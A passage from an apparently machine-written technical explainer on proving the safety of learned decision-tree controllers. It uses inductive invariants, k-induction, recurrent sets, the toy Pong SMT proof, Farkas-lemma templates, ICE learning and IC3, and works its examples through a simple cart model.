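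The remedy is to *strengthen* the candidate, which means adding conditions that exclude such states. Limiting the velocity to 0 ≤ v ≤ 1 excludes p = 7, v = 5, but still allows p = 7, v = 1, which leads to p = 8. The cart never reaches that state either, since it is always at rest by the time it gets to 7. To exclude it, the candidate has to take account of the move that the cart is already committed to. Its next position is p + v whatever the tree decides, which suggests the candidate

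0 ≤ v ≤ 1 and p + v ≤ 7.

It passes every check:

- **Start states.** Here v = 0 and p ≤ 1, so p + v ≤ 1.
- **Bad states.** Since v ≥ 0, p is at most p + v, and so at most 7.
- **A step with p ≤ 5.** The new velocity is 1, which is within the limits. The new sum is p′ + v′ = p + v + 1 ≤ 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.
- **A step with p > 5.** The new velocity is 0, so the new sum is p′ + v′ = p + v, which was at most 7 already.

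This proves that the cart never passes 7. In the candidate, v ≥ 0 excludes the bad states, v ≤ 1 is needed while the cart is accelerating, and p + v ≤ 7 continues to hold once the tree commands a stop.

The proof can also go in two stages. The velocity limits are inductive by themselves, because both leaves set v′ to 0 or 1. Given those limits, p + v ≤ 7 is also inductive. It is not inductive without them, because the state p = 5, v = 2 has sum 7 and its successor p = 7, v = 1 has sum 8. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley calls this an incremental proof and traces the advice to build proofs this way to Manna and Pnueli.

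Some proofs cannot be split up so simply. In one of Bradley's examples, x and y both start at 1, and each step replaces both with x + y. The claim is that y ≥ 1 always holds. This condition is not inductive on its own, because x = −1, y = 1 leads to y = 0. It becomes inductive when combined with x ≥ 0, which is not inductive on its own either, because x = 0, y = −1 leads to x = −1.

A slightly altered invariant may no longer be an invariant. *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* (2022) notes that if runs never leave a set, they may still leave a close approximation or a subset of it. On the cart, tightening p + v ≤ 7 to p + v ≤ 6.9 breaks the proof, because p = 5, v = 1 leads to p = 6, v = 1, with sum 7. Loosening v ≤ 1 to v ≤ 1.1 breaks it too, because p = 5, v = 1.1 leads to a sum of 7.1. So anyone who rounds the numbers in an invariant has to run the queries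 again.

### What a failed check means

*Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes* explains that each of the three queries requires a different change to the set when it fails. If the first fails, the solver returns a start state that the set has to include. If the third fails, it returns a bad state that the set has to exclude. If the second fails, it returns a pair of states, s and s′, and the set has to either include s′ or exclude s.

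A failed second query does not show that the system is unsafe. The candidate p ≤ 7 failed even though the cart was safe. The candidate p ≤ 6 fails similarly, for example at p = 6, v = 1, which leads to p = 7. But this time the cart can actually exceed the bound, because a cart that starts at p = 1 is in that state after six steps. The induction query contains no start states, so its failure does not distinguish between the two cases. A bounded check can confirm that a run reaches the state in question, but if it finds no such run, a longer one might still exist.

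Krishna, Puhrsch and Wies (2015), in *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees*, explain that a successful candidate invariant must contain every state the system can reach and exclude every state from which the system can go on to fail. If any state belongs to both groups, the system is unsafe and no such invariant exists. Otherwise, many states often belong to neither group, so a proof can use a much simpler set than the exact set of reachable states.

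One systematic repair is to assume that the state at the start of a failed step is unreachable and exclude it. Sometimes one exclusion is enough. Govind V K, Vizel and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolating Strong Induction*, give the example of a counter that goes up to 64 and then resets to 0, with the safety condition that it stays below 66. The only counterexample to induction is 65, and the proof succeeds once the candidate excludes it.

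The cart's variables are real numbers, so excluding the state p = 7, v = 5 would still leave infinitely many offending states, such as p = 7, v = 4.9. De Moura and colleagues therefore exclude all the offending states at once. They describe these states with a formula that mentions the later states, then eliminate the later states from the formula. For the cart, substituting p + v for p′ turns the condition p′ ≤ 7 into p + v ≤ 7, so the new candidate is p ≤ 7 and p + v ≤ 7.

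This still fails, with p = 5, v = 2 as before. The new sum p′ + v′ exceeds 7 only in the left-hand mode, where it equals p + v + 1. A second round of substitution therefore adds a condition for that mode:

p ≤ 7, p + v ≤ 7, and p + v ≤ 6 whenever p ≤ 5.

This candidate passes. After a step with p ≤ 5, the new sum is at most 6 + 1 = 7, and if the cart is still at or below 5, its new velocity is 1, so the sum is at most 6. After a step with p > 5, the velocity is 0, so the sum equals the new position, which is at most 7.

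This invariant is the largest inductive one for this safety condition, because every state it excludes leads past 7 within two steps. It even contains p = 5, v = −100, a state that never occurs but is harmless to include. The hand-made invariant with 0 ≤ v ≤ 1 lies inside it. If a start state were ever excluded, the system would violate the safety condition from that state. The process of excluding states may also never end, which is one reason programs that search for invariants automatically also use other strategies.

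### Assuming several safe states in a row

Another way to rescue p ≤ 7 is to leave the condition as it is and assume more about the past. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, introduced this method, now known as *k-induction*, for digital circuits. It has two parts. A bounded check shows that the first k states of every run are safe. Then the solver looks for k consecutive safe states followed by a bad one:

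Safe(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ Safe(s₁) ∧ … ∧ Safe(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬Safe(sₖ).

Here s₀ can be any safe state, not only a start state. If both queries are unsatisfiable, the system is safe for all time. If a run did fail, its first bad state could not be among the first k states, because the first query is unsatisfiable. It would therefore come directly after k safe states, which is impossible because the second query is also unsatisfiable. *Formalizing the Soundness of the Encoding Methods of SAT-based Model Checking* (2020) proves this formally, with one case for the first k states and complete induction for the rest.

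With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. The numbering varies between papers, and Sheeran and colleagues count ordinary induction as depth 0.

On the cart, p ≤ 7 needs k = 3:

| k | Safe states in a row, as (p, v) | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 5) | (12, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 2), (7, 1) | (8, 0) |
| 3 | no sequence leads past 7 | – |

The reason is that the tree overwrites the velocity at every step, so only the first state can have a velocity that the tree did not choose. Suppose three consecutive safe states have positions p₀, p₁ and p₂, and the next position p₃ is above 7. Since p₂ ≤ 7, the velocity at p₂ must be 1, which the tree commands only if p₁ ≤ 5. The tree also set the velocity at p₁, which is therefore at most 1, so p₂ ≤ 6 and p₃ ≤ 7, a contradiction. With k = 2, the sequence starts at p₁, so the velocity there is arbitrary, and a value of 2 allows p₃ to exceed 7.

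The first part of the method is easy here. The first three positions are p₀, p₀ and p₀ + 1, where p₀ is now the cart's actual starting position, so none of them exceeds 2.

Extra facts about the system can make a smaller k sufficient. If the query also assumes 0 ≤ v ≤ 1, which we have already proved, then k = 2 is enough for the cart, because velocities outside that range are excluded. Ordinary induction still fails, at p = 7, v = 1. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) explains that induction can fail for computer programs for a similar reason. A loop counter may only ever be positive, but the induction query also includes negative values unless an additional invariant excludes them.

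Brain and colleagues note that a k-inductive condition is also (k + 1)-inductive, so raising k never loses a proof. A proof by k-induction also gives an ordinary invariant, the set of states that are safe now and stay safe for the next k − 1 steps. For the cart with k = 3, these are the states where p, p + v and p + v + v′ are all at most 7. Writing out v′ for the two leaves gives exactly the invariant that the repeated exclusions produced.

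For the piecewise linear systems considered here, this conversion always works in principle, because the later states can be eliminated from a formula in linear real arithmetic. Govind V K and colleagues note that the result may be exponentially larger than the original condition in the worst case, although this seldom happens in practice. So k-induction allows a simpler condition but requires a harder query, with k copies of T instead of one. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) applies k-induction to neural-network controllers, where each additional step requires another copy of the whole network.

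### When no k is enough

Suppose the cart starts only at p = 0.5 and the safety condition is tightened to p ≤ 6.5. The condition holds because the cart stops at exactly 6.5, but k-induction cannot prove it for any k. A cart at p = 5 with v = 1 moves to 6 and then to 7, which violates the condition. Before 5 it could have been at 4, before that at 3, and so on without limit, always with v = 1. These positions all satisfy p ≤ 6.5, so the solver can put any number of safe states before the failure. Repeatedly excluding the states that lead to the failure doesn't end either, because each round only removes positions one unit further back.

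De Moura and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which an integer x starts at 0 and grows by 2 at each step. It never equals 3, but k-induction cannot prove this for any k, because the sequence …, −3, −1, 1 can be arbitrarily long before it reaches 3. According to *Software Verification with PDR* (2019), the safety condition of a program is often not k-inductive for any k.

Sheeran and colleagues proposed requiring that all states in the sequence differ. For a system with finitely many states, this guarantees that some k will work if the system is safe, because a sequence can no longer go round a loop of unreachable safe states any number of times before reaching a bad one. It doesn't help with the cart, whose infinitely many positions allow sequences of any length without a repeat. It also changes nothing for any deterministic closed loop. Once such a system repeats a state, it goes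 round the same cycle forever, so a sequence that ends in its first bad state never contains a repeat. The restriction can only matter when a state has several possible successors, as with wind or missed commands.

The proof needs an additional invariant, because looking further back is not enough on its own. The cart never goes below 0, and its velocity stays between 0 and 1. If the query assumes both, sequences of safe states that end in a failure can no longer extend indefinitely into the past. The longest starts at rest at 0 and has eight safe states, with positions 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the proof succeeds with k = 9. Ordinary induction also works if the invariant is the set of eight states that the cart actually visits from p = 0.5.

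### Sets that runs leave and re-enter

An inductive invariant is a set that no run ever leaves. A set that runs leave but always return to is sometimes easier to find. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) calls such a set recurrent, and τ-recurrent if each return happens within a time limit τ. The time limit matters for a solver because no fixed number of copies of T can confirm that a run will eventually return.

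A system can return to a set of safe states on time and still reach an unsafe state along the way. Let R be the set of states in which the cart is at rest somewhere between 0 and 7. The cart leaves R when it starts to move, but it always comes to rest again in R within eight steps. Suppose the cart must not be moving while it is between 3 and 4. Every state in R satisfies this rule because the cart is at rest, but a cart that starts at 0.5 breaks the rule before it returns to R, when it passes 3.5 at velocity 1.

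To prove safety, we must also check what happens between visits. With m as the maximum number of steps to return, three things have to hold:

- R contains all the start states.
- Every run that starts in R is back in R after at least one and at most m steps.
- No run that starts in R visits a bad state at any step from 0 to m.

Then the system is safe for all time. Any run can be divided into pieces at its visits to R. Each piece starts in R and ends at the next visit, at most m steps later, so it contains no bad state. Since the run keeps returning to R forever, the pieces cover the whole run.

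The last two conditions are bounded checks that start from every state in R instead of only from the start states. For the cart with safety condition p ≤ 7 and m = 8, both succeed, so "at rest between 0 and 7" gives another proof that the cart never passes 7. This set is simpler to describe than 0 ≤ v ≤ 1 and p + v ≤ 7, but the proof needs eight copies of T instead of one. With m = 1, every run from R must be back in R after one step, so R is an ordinary inductive invariant.

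For continuous time, *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) also requires that the set contain no state that can reach the unsafe region within the time limit τ. The paper's formal definition is weaker, because it excludes only states from which every control signal leads into the unsafe region. This is not enough when the control signal has yet to be chosen, since one signal might avoid the region while another passes through it and still returns to the set in time. The two conditions are equivalent when the controller is fixed and the plant is deterministic, because each state then has only one possible trajectory.

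For toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within a fixed number of steps. They call this an inductive invariant, although the ball leaves the upper half every time it travels down to the paddle.

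## The toy Pong proof

Bastani and colleagues gave an early SMT proof that a learned tree policy is safe for all time, using a toy version of the video game Pong. The proof uses the return argument from the end of the previous section, so the solver only has to check one trip of the ball down the screen and back.

### The game

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Bastani and colleagues keep one player, whose paddle moves along the bottom of the screen, and put a wall in place of the opponent. Five real numbers describe the state:

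| Variable | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| x | horizontal position of the ball | 0 to 30 |
| y | height of the ball | 0 to 20 |
| vₓ | horizontal velocity of the ball | −2 to 2 |
| v_y | vertical velocity of the ball | −2 to −1, or 1 to 2 |
| xₚ | centre of the paddle | 0 to 30 |

At each step the controller moves the paddle left, moves it right or leaves it in place. The ball travels in a straight line and bounces off the sides, the top and the paddle without losing speed. The paddle extends 4 units to each side of its centre, and the player loses when the ball reaches the bottom beyond either end:

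y = 0 ∧ (x ≤ xₚ − 4 ∨ x ≥ xₚ + 4).

The bounces are piecewise linear. A ball at x = 29 with vₓ = 2 would be at 31 after one step, so the right wall sends it back to 29 with vₓ = −2. One way to write this rule is x′ = 60 − (x + vₓ) and vₓ′ = −vₓ whenever x + vₓ > 30. The other surfaces have similar rules. Each bounce only reverses the sign of one velocity, so the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds never change.

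Written this way, the plant has three horizontal cases (left wall, right wall, neither) and five vertical cases (top wall, paddle, a miss on the left, a miss on the right, no contact), which makes 15 pieces. The tree has 31 nodes, including 16 leaves, so the closed loop has up to 16 × 15 = 240 modes.

### One trip of the ball

Let Y₀ be the set of states with the ball in the upper half of the screen, 10 ≤ y ≤ 20. The claim is that from every state in Y₀, the ball is in Y₀ again within

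⌈2 · 20 / 1⌉ = 40 steps,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The screen is 20 units high, so a trip from top to bottom and back is 40 units, and the ball covers at least 1 unit of height per step. The bound is generous. A ball that is about to leave the upper half has roughly 10 units to fall and 10 to climb, so it returns within 21 steps. A longer horizon makes the formula bigger but not wrong, because the claim only requires a return at some step up to 40. A ball that is still in the upper half after one step has already met the requirement.

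In general, the return argument also needs a check that the system stays safe between visits. Toy Pong does not need a separate query for this because a lost game cannot resume, so a ball that returns to the upper half cannot have passed the paddle on the way. The next trip starts from Y₀ again, so the same claim covers it and, by induction, every later trip.

The formula therefore has to treat a loss as final, for instance by letting a missed ball fall below 0 and keep falling. Game simulators often put the ball back in play after a lost point. If the formula did the same, the ball would return to the upper half after every loss, and the check would pass for any controller, even one that never moves the paddle.

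The lower limit on vertical speed also matters, because without it no fixed horizon would cover every case. A ball with a vertical speed of 0.01 would take about 2,000 steps to leave the upper half and come back, and a slower one would take longer. The ball never changes speed, so assuming the limit at the start is enough.

Bastani and colleagues simplify the query in two ways. They start only from states in which the ball is falling, because a rising ball in the upper half hits the top wall and falls again without any help from the paddle. And instead of waiting for the ball to reach Y₀, they look for a step at which v_y > 0. Only the paddle can turn a falling ball around, so once the ball is rising, the paddle has caught it and nothing can stop it from reaching the upper half. The solver now searches for a run that satisfies

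y₀ ≥ 10 ∧ v_y < 0 at step 0 ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(s₃₉, s₄₀) ∧ v_y ≤ 0 at steps 1 to 40.

In such a run, the ball starts falling in the upper half and never comes back up. If no such run exists, the player never loses from any start in the upper half.

The query lets the solver choose any position and any allowed velocity for the falling ball. A proof for all these starting states would therefore also cover an opponent at the top of the screen who returns the ball in any direction within the speed limits, even though the model contains only a wall.

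### Where the paddle starts

When the ball returns to the upper half, the paddle may be anywhere, and the next trip starts from there. The start set Y₀ has to include all those paddle positions, or the proof for one trip does not extend to all later trips. Bastani and colleagues define Y₀ by the height of the ball alone, so it includes every paddle position from 0 to 30.

However, this makes the claim very demanding. Suppose the ball starts at height 10, falls 2 units per step and lands at x = 30, while the paddle starts at 0. The paddle has five steps to get within 4 units of the landing point, so it must travel more than 26 units, an average of more than 5.2 units per step. If the paddle can't move that fast, no controller can pass the check from every state in Y₀.

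The paper does not give the paddle's speed. If the paddle was fast enough, the argument is complete. If it was slower, Z3 can only have returned "unsatisfiable" for a narrower set of starts, such as those with the paddle near the middle. The proof would then also need to show that the paddle is back in this range each time a new trip begins, which the published property does not include.

### The losing run

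Bastani and colleagues first trained a neural network with 600 neurons to play the game. It lasted the full 250 steps in all 50 test games. They then used VIPER to distill the network into the 31-node tree, which also played perfectly.

Z3 nevertheless found a losing run. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss it. Threshold controllers are prone to this because the tree moves the paddle right on one side of a threshold and left on the other, so the paddle goes back and forth across it. If the paddle does move more than 5 units per step, a single move is longer than half the paddle, so whether it hits the ball could depend on the ball arriving one step earlier or later.

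The run is a real failure of the modelled game, because the formula describes the bounces and the tree exactly. The original network did not lose from the same start, so the distillation introduced this mistake. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network loses from some other start.

They examined the run by hand and found two repairs:

- **Changing the tree.** In one region of the state space, the tree chose a clearly poor action that led to the miss. They added a new test at the root that catches this case and chooses a safer action.
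- **Changing the game.** They made the paddle one unit longer, so that it extends 4.5 units to each side instead of 4.

They ran the check again for each repair, and both times Z3 proved that no losing run remained. They had to repeat the full check because changing the action in one state changes every later state of the runs that pass through it, and some of those runs might then fail elsewhere. The first repair gives a safe controller for the original game. The second keeps the original controller and proves it safe for an easier game. In a physical system, making the game easier would mean replacing part of the machine.

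Every check took just under 5 seconds. With 16 leaves and 40 steps, the tree could produce 16⁴⁰ sequences of leaves, or about 10⁴⁸, so Z3 must have ruled out enormous numbers of them at once. Each check put all the steps into one formula, which *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) calls one-shot verification. The paper compares this with computing the set of reachable states a few steps at a time. The second method needs only a few copies of the controller in each formula and is often more tractable, but errors in the computed sets carry over from one stage to the next, so it can raise false alarms.

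The result is good evidence against relying on test scores. Fifty perfect games only exclude failure rates above about 6%, as calculated earlier, and the tree failed only in a small part of the state space. König and colleagues found much rarer failures in one of the VIPER trees they trained for cart-pole, which had a near-maximal score but failed from 12 of 100 million sampled start states. A test of 1,000 games would have had about a 0.01% chance of including one of those starts.

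### Why not Atari Pong

Bastani and colleagues could not check whether their 769-node tree for the real Atari game ever loses, because they had no model of the game's dynamics that they could write into T. The simulator computes the next state for any single state and action, but a solver needs a formula that covers every state and action.

Marzari and colleagues describe the same requirement for neural-network policies. A question about whole runs becomes a reachability problem only when the dynamics are known or can be approximated by a conservative model, one that includes everything the real system might do. For Atari Pong, such a model could let the opponent return the ball at any speed and angle, much like the wind in the earlier cart example. It would still need reliable rules for the player's paddle and the bounces.

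Instead, Bastani and colleagues computed the margins reported earlier, which are the distances from five states to the nearest change of action. Computing them requires only the tree and took just under 2.9 seconds per state. They compared this with Reluplex, an SMT-based tool for neural networks, on a network trained for the same game. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour, even though it only had to find each distance to within 0.1, while the tree's distances were accurate to within 0.00001.

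So the tree was much easier to analyse, but a large margin does not prevent a loss. A controller that always moves the paddle up never changes its action, however far the state shifts, but it would lose almost every point.

### Later work

An undated article on the Safe RL Team website describes an independent reproduction of the toy Pong proof. Its author rebuilt the game, trained a new network and distilled it into a tree much larger than the original. Z3 proved this tree safe in about 38 seconds on a 2021 laptop. The whole check took fewer than 300 lines of code, partly because the author kept the tree and the ball's equations separate instead of writing out every mode. The experiments also confirmed that the printed "or" in the transition constraint has to be an "and".

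The author had to guess the paddle's speed and first tried 1 unit per step, which made perfect play impossible. In this version the ball and the paddle both start in the middle of the screen, and the author calculated that the paddle needs a speed of at least 1.5. In the hardest case, the ball falls from height 10 at a speed of 4/3 while moving sideways at speed 2, and it lands in the corner after 7.5 steps, 15 units from the paddle's starting point. The paddle has to cover 11 of those units, or about 1.47 per step, which supports the author's figure.

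That is much less than the 5.2 units per step needed when the paddle can start anywhere. If the reproduction kept the paddle close to 1.5, its check must have covered only some of the states in Y₀, and the question about linking the trips applies to it too.

Vasic and colleagues extended the method to MoËT policies, a larger class in which a gate picks one of several decision trees. They trained these policies for five games, including Atari Pong, where the best ones reached the maximum score. They ran the solver only on cart-pole, with the same ten-step horizon and linear approximation that Bastani and colleagues had used there, and every policy they checked passed.

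The time depended mainly on the number of trees. The checks took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight. Tree depth had a visible effect only when there were few trees. The gate is a likely reason, because it compares one pair of weighted sums with two trees but 28 pairs with eight, and the formula repeats these comparisons for each of the ten steps. Each comparison also involves all four state variables, whereas an ordinary tree test bounds only one.

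More trees were not always necessary. On cart-pole, the best MoËT policies had two trees with no tests at all, one for each action, so the gate made the whole decision. One of them pushes the cart right whenever

2.18p + 7.22v + 20.64θ + 25.33ω > −1

and left otherwise. It agreed with the original network more than 99% of the time, compared with 97% for the best VIPER tree, which had a depth of 6.

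Bastani and colleagues repaired their tree by hand and suggested automatic repair for future work. König and colleagues have since built a system that repairs trees automatically, using set propagation instead of an SMT solver. When their verifier finds a set of states that violates the requirement, the system traces it back through the recorded actions to earlier states, from which a better policy could still avoid the failure. It then trains the tree further, starting half of the new training runs from those states, and verifies the result again.

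They tested this on mountain car, where the car had to reach its goal within 200 steps from every allowed start position. None of the 12 original trees passed. After at most five rounds of repair, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that the verifier proved correct. The same procedure without the traced-back states succeeded in 46 of 60, so most of the improvement came from further training and repeated verification, and less from the counterexamples.

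## Finding invariants automatically

Bastani and colleagues chose the upper half of the Pong screen by hand, and the invariant for the cart came from reasoning about its motion. To find an invariant automatically, a program has to decide whether there exists a set such that, for all states, the three conditions for an inductive invariant hold.

Checking a given set takes only three solver queries, each searching for a state that violates a condition. When the set is unknown, the question is whether there exists a set that meets the conditions for all states, and negating that claim no longer produces a plain search for one state. No algorithm can answer this question for every system. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1998 result by Asarin and Maler that safety is undecidable even for systems with very simple piecewise-constant dynamics. Every method therefore either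 searches a limited family of sets or risks running forever.

### Solving for the constants

One way to limit the search is to fix the shape of the set and leave only some constants open. For the cart with safety condition p ≤ 7, such a *template* is

0 ≤ v ≤ 1 and p + v ≤ d,

with d unknown. The task is now to find a number d that makes the three conditions true for all p and v. *Compositional Safety Verification with Max-SMT* (2015) describes the usual way to remove the "for all", which is Farkas' lemma, a classic theorem about linear inequalities.

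The inequalities x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 3 imply x + 2y ≤ 8, and to prove it we add the first to twice the second. According to Farkas' lemma, every linear consequence has a proof of this kind. Suppose the inequalities a₁·x ≤ b₁, …, aₘ·x ≤ bₘ have at least one solution. Then they imply c·x ≤ d exactly when there are multipliers λ₁, …, λₘ ≥ 0 with

λ₁a₁ + … + λₘaₘ = c and λ₁b₁ + … + λₘbₘ ≤ d.

If the inequalities have no solution, we can choose multipliers so that the weighted inequalities add up to a contradiction such as 1 ≤ 0. This eliminates the states x, leaving only a search for numbers.

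In the cart's mode p ≤ 5, the new velocity is 1, so the new sum is p + v + 1. For the step to stay inside the set, the conclusion p + v ≤ d − 1 has to follow from these premises:

| Multiplier | Premise |
|---|---|
| λ₁ | p ≤ 5 |
| λ₂ | v ≤ 1 |
| λ₃ | −v ≤ 0 |
| μ | p + v ≤ d |

Matching the coefficients of p and v and comparing the constants gives

λ₁ + μ = 1, λ₂ − λ₃ + μ = 1, 5λ₁ + λ₂ + μd ≤ d − 1.

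With μ = 0 and λ₃ = 0, the first two multipliers are 1 and the last condition becomes 6 ≤ d − 1, so d ≥ 7. No other value of μ allows a smaller d, because eliminating the λs leaves (1 − μ)(d − 6) ≥ 1 with μ between 0 and 1.

In the mode p > 5, the new velocity is 0 and the new sum is p + v, which is already at most d, so μ = 1 works for every d. For the safety condition, adding p + v ≤ d and −v ≤ 0 gives p ≤ d, so d must be at most 7. The start states only require d ≥ 1. The only solution is d = 7, which gives the invariant found by hand earlier.

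The difficulty is the term μd, a product of two unknowns. It arises because the template is both a premise and the conclusion of the one-step condition, so a multiplier multiplies the template's unknown constants. The condition on start states has only known numbers in its premises, so it stays linear. In *Linear Invariant Generation Using Non-Linear Constraint Solving*, Colón, Sankaranarayanan and Sipma treat all the coefficients of an inequality as unknown, so in their version μ multiplies each of them.

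A common shortcut is to guess μ. *Affine Disjunctive Invariant Generation with Farkas' Lemma* (Ke, Fu et al., 2023) describes the choices 0 and 1. With μ = 0, the mode's other conditions alone must guarantee the inequality. With μ = 1, the expression in the inequality must not increase during the step. The cart needs 0 in one mode and 1 in the other, so a program that used the same value everywhere would miss the cart's invariant. Trying both values in every mode keeps the constraints linear, but it gives the solver one more choice per mode and still misses an invariant that needs μ = 0.5.

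Without such shortcuts, the method finds every invariant of the chosen shape. Colón and colleagues contrast this with abstract interpretation, which computes with sets of states and extrapolates to make sure the computation ends. In one of their examples, i starts at 1 and only increases. Their method finds the invariant i ≥ 1, but a well-known analysis based on abstract interpretation misses it. However, solving the nonlinear constraints exactly can take exponential time. With more than one unknown inequality per program location, Colón and colleagues found the constraints too complex for all but the smallest systems.

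A template also fails when no invariant has its shape. The cart that starts only at p = 0.5 is safe under the condition p ≤ 6.5, but the template requires both d ≥ 7 and d ≤ 6.5. Adding more linear inequalities would not help, because any list of them joined by "and" describes a convex set, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The cart visits p = 4.5 and p = 5.5 at velocity 1, so a convex invariant would also have to contain p = 5 at velocity 1, and from there the cart reaches p = 7, which is unsafe.

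Ke and colleagues relax this restriction by giving each branch of a program its own template, similar to one per mode. In their example, x counts up from 0 while y stays at 50, and once x reaches 50 both grow together. The method finds "y = 50 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 49" for the first phase and x = y for the second. No single convex set could describe both phases as precisely. Separate templates would still not help with the cart that starts at 0.5. Its left-hand mode contains p = 3.5 and p = 4.5 at velocity 1, so a convex set for that mode also contains p = 4, which leads to 7 too.

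### Learning the set from counterexamples

A program can also guess a set, check it and learn from any failed check, instead of solving for the set. *ICE* (Garg, Loding and colleagues, 2013) introduced a widely used version of this method, named after the implications, counterexamples and examples it learns from. A *learner* proposes a set and an SMT solver runs the three queries. If one fails, the learner records the solver's answer (a start state, a bad state, or a pair s → s′ in which the step leaves the set) and proposes a new set consistent with every answer recorded so far.

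On the cart with p ≤ 7, the exchange might go as follows, with states written as (p, v):

| Proposed set | Solver's answer | New record |
|---|---|---|
| all states | bad state (8, 0) | (8, 0) is out |
| no states | start state (0, 0) | (0, 0) is in |
| p ≤ 7 | (7, 5) → (12, 0) | (7, 5) is out, because 12 is bad |
| p ≤ 7, v ≤ 0 | (0, 0) → (0, 1) | (0, 1) is in, because (0, 0) is |
| p ≤ 7, v ≤ 1 | (7, 1) → (8, 0) | (7, 1) is out, because 8 is bad |
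| p + v ≤ 7, v ≤ 1 | bad state (8, −1) | (8, −1) is out |
| p + v ≤ 7, 0 ≤ v ≤ 1 | none | – |

Often, it is not known whether either state in a pair (s, s′) belongs in the invariant, so the learner records the rule that if s is in the invariant, s′ must be too. If the records require a state to be both in the invariant and outside it, the system is unsafe.

The learner is often itself a decision-tree learner, and its tree has nothing to do with the controller. The controller's tree is fixed throughout the search and returns an action. The learner's tree changes in every round and returns "in" or "out". For the cart, it could be:

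```
p ≤ 6 ?
├─ yes:  v ≤ 1 ?
│        ├─ yes:  in
│        └─ no:   out
└─ no:   p ≤ 7 ?
         ├─ yes:  v ≤ 0 ?
         │        ├─ yes:  in
         │        └─ no:   out
         └─ no:   out
```

This is another inductive invariant. From p ≤ 5 the cart reaches at most 6. From positions between 5 and 6 it reaches at most 7, arrives with velocity 0, and never moves forwards again. The set is not convex, so no single list of inequalities could describe it, but a tree can describe any combination of its tests.

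The original tree-based version of ICE gets its tests by listing all inequalities of a simple form, such as ±x ± y ≤ c, and raises the limit on c when they don't suffice. *Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes* derives the tests from the recorded states instead. It covers the states marked "in" with convex sets, merges these sets as long as no "out" state falls inside, and uses their edges as tests. The tree learner then drops the edges it doesn't need. Dropping edges matters because the sets fit tightly around a few recorded states, whereas invariants often extend without limit in some direction.

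The paper compares these methods on 164 integer programs with 2 to 10 variables, with a limit of 30 minutes per program. The programs are small loops from a competition, not controllers. The method that takes tests from the records solved 154 of them, while an otherwise identical version that enumerates tests solved 122.

The loop can run forever, because each answer may rule out only one of infinitely many wrong sets. A learner that tried p + v ≤ 6.9, then 6.99, then 6.999, and so on would receive a new pair each time and never reach 7.

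Krishna and colleagues use a simpler scheme that runs the program many times, collects good and bad states, fits one tree to them and checks it. They found that large samples usually made further rounds unnecessary. They support this with a theorem on how large a sample must be for the tree to misclassify few states with high probability. But a single misclassified state can make an inductive proof fail. The theorem also assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as the states that matter, which they admit is hard to justify. The solver must therefore still check the tree.

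### Blocking the way to bad states

ICE treats the system as a black box that supplies examples. Bradley's IC3 algorithm, also known as property-directed reachability (PDR), works backwards from the bad states and uses the solver to show why the system cannot reach them.

IC3 maintains a sequence of sets F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ contains exactly the start states. Each later set Fᵢ contains every state that the system can reach in at most i steps, and usually many others, but no bad state. The main loop has four parts:

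1. Ask the solver for a state s in the last set that leads to a bad state in one step.
2. Ask whether any other state in the set before it leads to s. If so, deal with that predecessor first, in the same way. If the chain of predecessors arrives at a start state, it is a failing run.
3. If nothing leads to s, *block* it by removing it from the sets, together with as many similar states as the same argument excludes.
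4. When no such s remains, add a new set to the sequence and carry over every block that still holds there. If two neighbouring sets are now equal, stop.

Every step from a state in Fᵢ ends in Fᵢ₊₁. If the two sets are equal, no step leaves the set, so it is an inductive invariant. Each query contains only one copy of T, whereas k-induction needs k copies.

For the cart with p ≤ 7, the solver may first return the state (7, 5), which leads to position 12. Removing it alone would again achieve little, but IC3 can block every state with v > 1 because the cart starts at rest and the tree commands only velocities of 0 or 1.

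The solver may next return (7, 1), which leads to 8. To have velocity 1, the cart must have been at 5 or below one step earlier, and its velocity then was at most 1 because of the first block. It can therefore be no further than 6. The same argument excludes every state with p > 6 and v > 0, so IC3 blocks them all. What remains is

p ≤ 7, v ≤ 1, and either p ≤ 6 or v ≤ 0.

No state in this set leads past 7, so the search ends after two blocks. The learner's tree described the same set.

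The method's success depends on how well it generalises. The cart that starts at 0.5 with limit 6.5 can cause the same trouble here as in k-induction. If each block removes only a narrow range of positions, the next predecessor is always one unit further back, and the sequence of sets may never converge. *Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes* likewise finds that the performance of Spacer, an IC3-based solver built into Z3, depends on how well it generalises. In that comparison, Spacer solved 136 of the 164 programs. It found 18 failures, the most of any tool, but proved 118 programs safe, compared with 137 for the tree learner with its most flexible kind of convex set.

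### Searching for the controller and the proof together

All of these methods take the controller as given. If the designer can change it, the solver can instead search for a controller and its proof together. The lookup tables of Huang and colleagues, described earlier, have one input per cell, and the solver has to choose all the inputs, the invariant and the whole-number ranks that prove progress towards the goal.

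The exact set of states that a cell leads to can have an awkward shape. Huang and colleagues therefore cut the state space into pieces and round that set to whole pieces in two ways. Rounding outwards keeps every piece that the successors touch, and rounding inwards keeps only the pieces that they fill completely. The algorithm then solves two SMT problems in each round:

- With outward rounding, the conditions are stricter than necessary. If they have a solution, the algorithm returns the controller with its proof.
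- With inward rounding, the conditions are too lenient. If even these have no solution, no controller of this form has such a proof, and the algorithm reports that.

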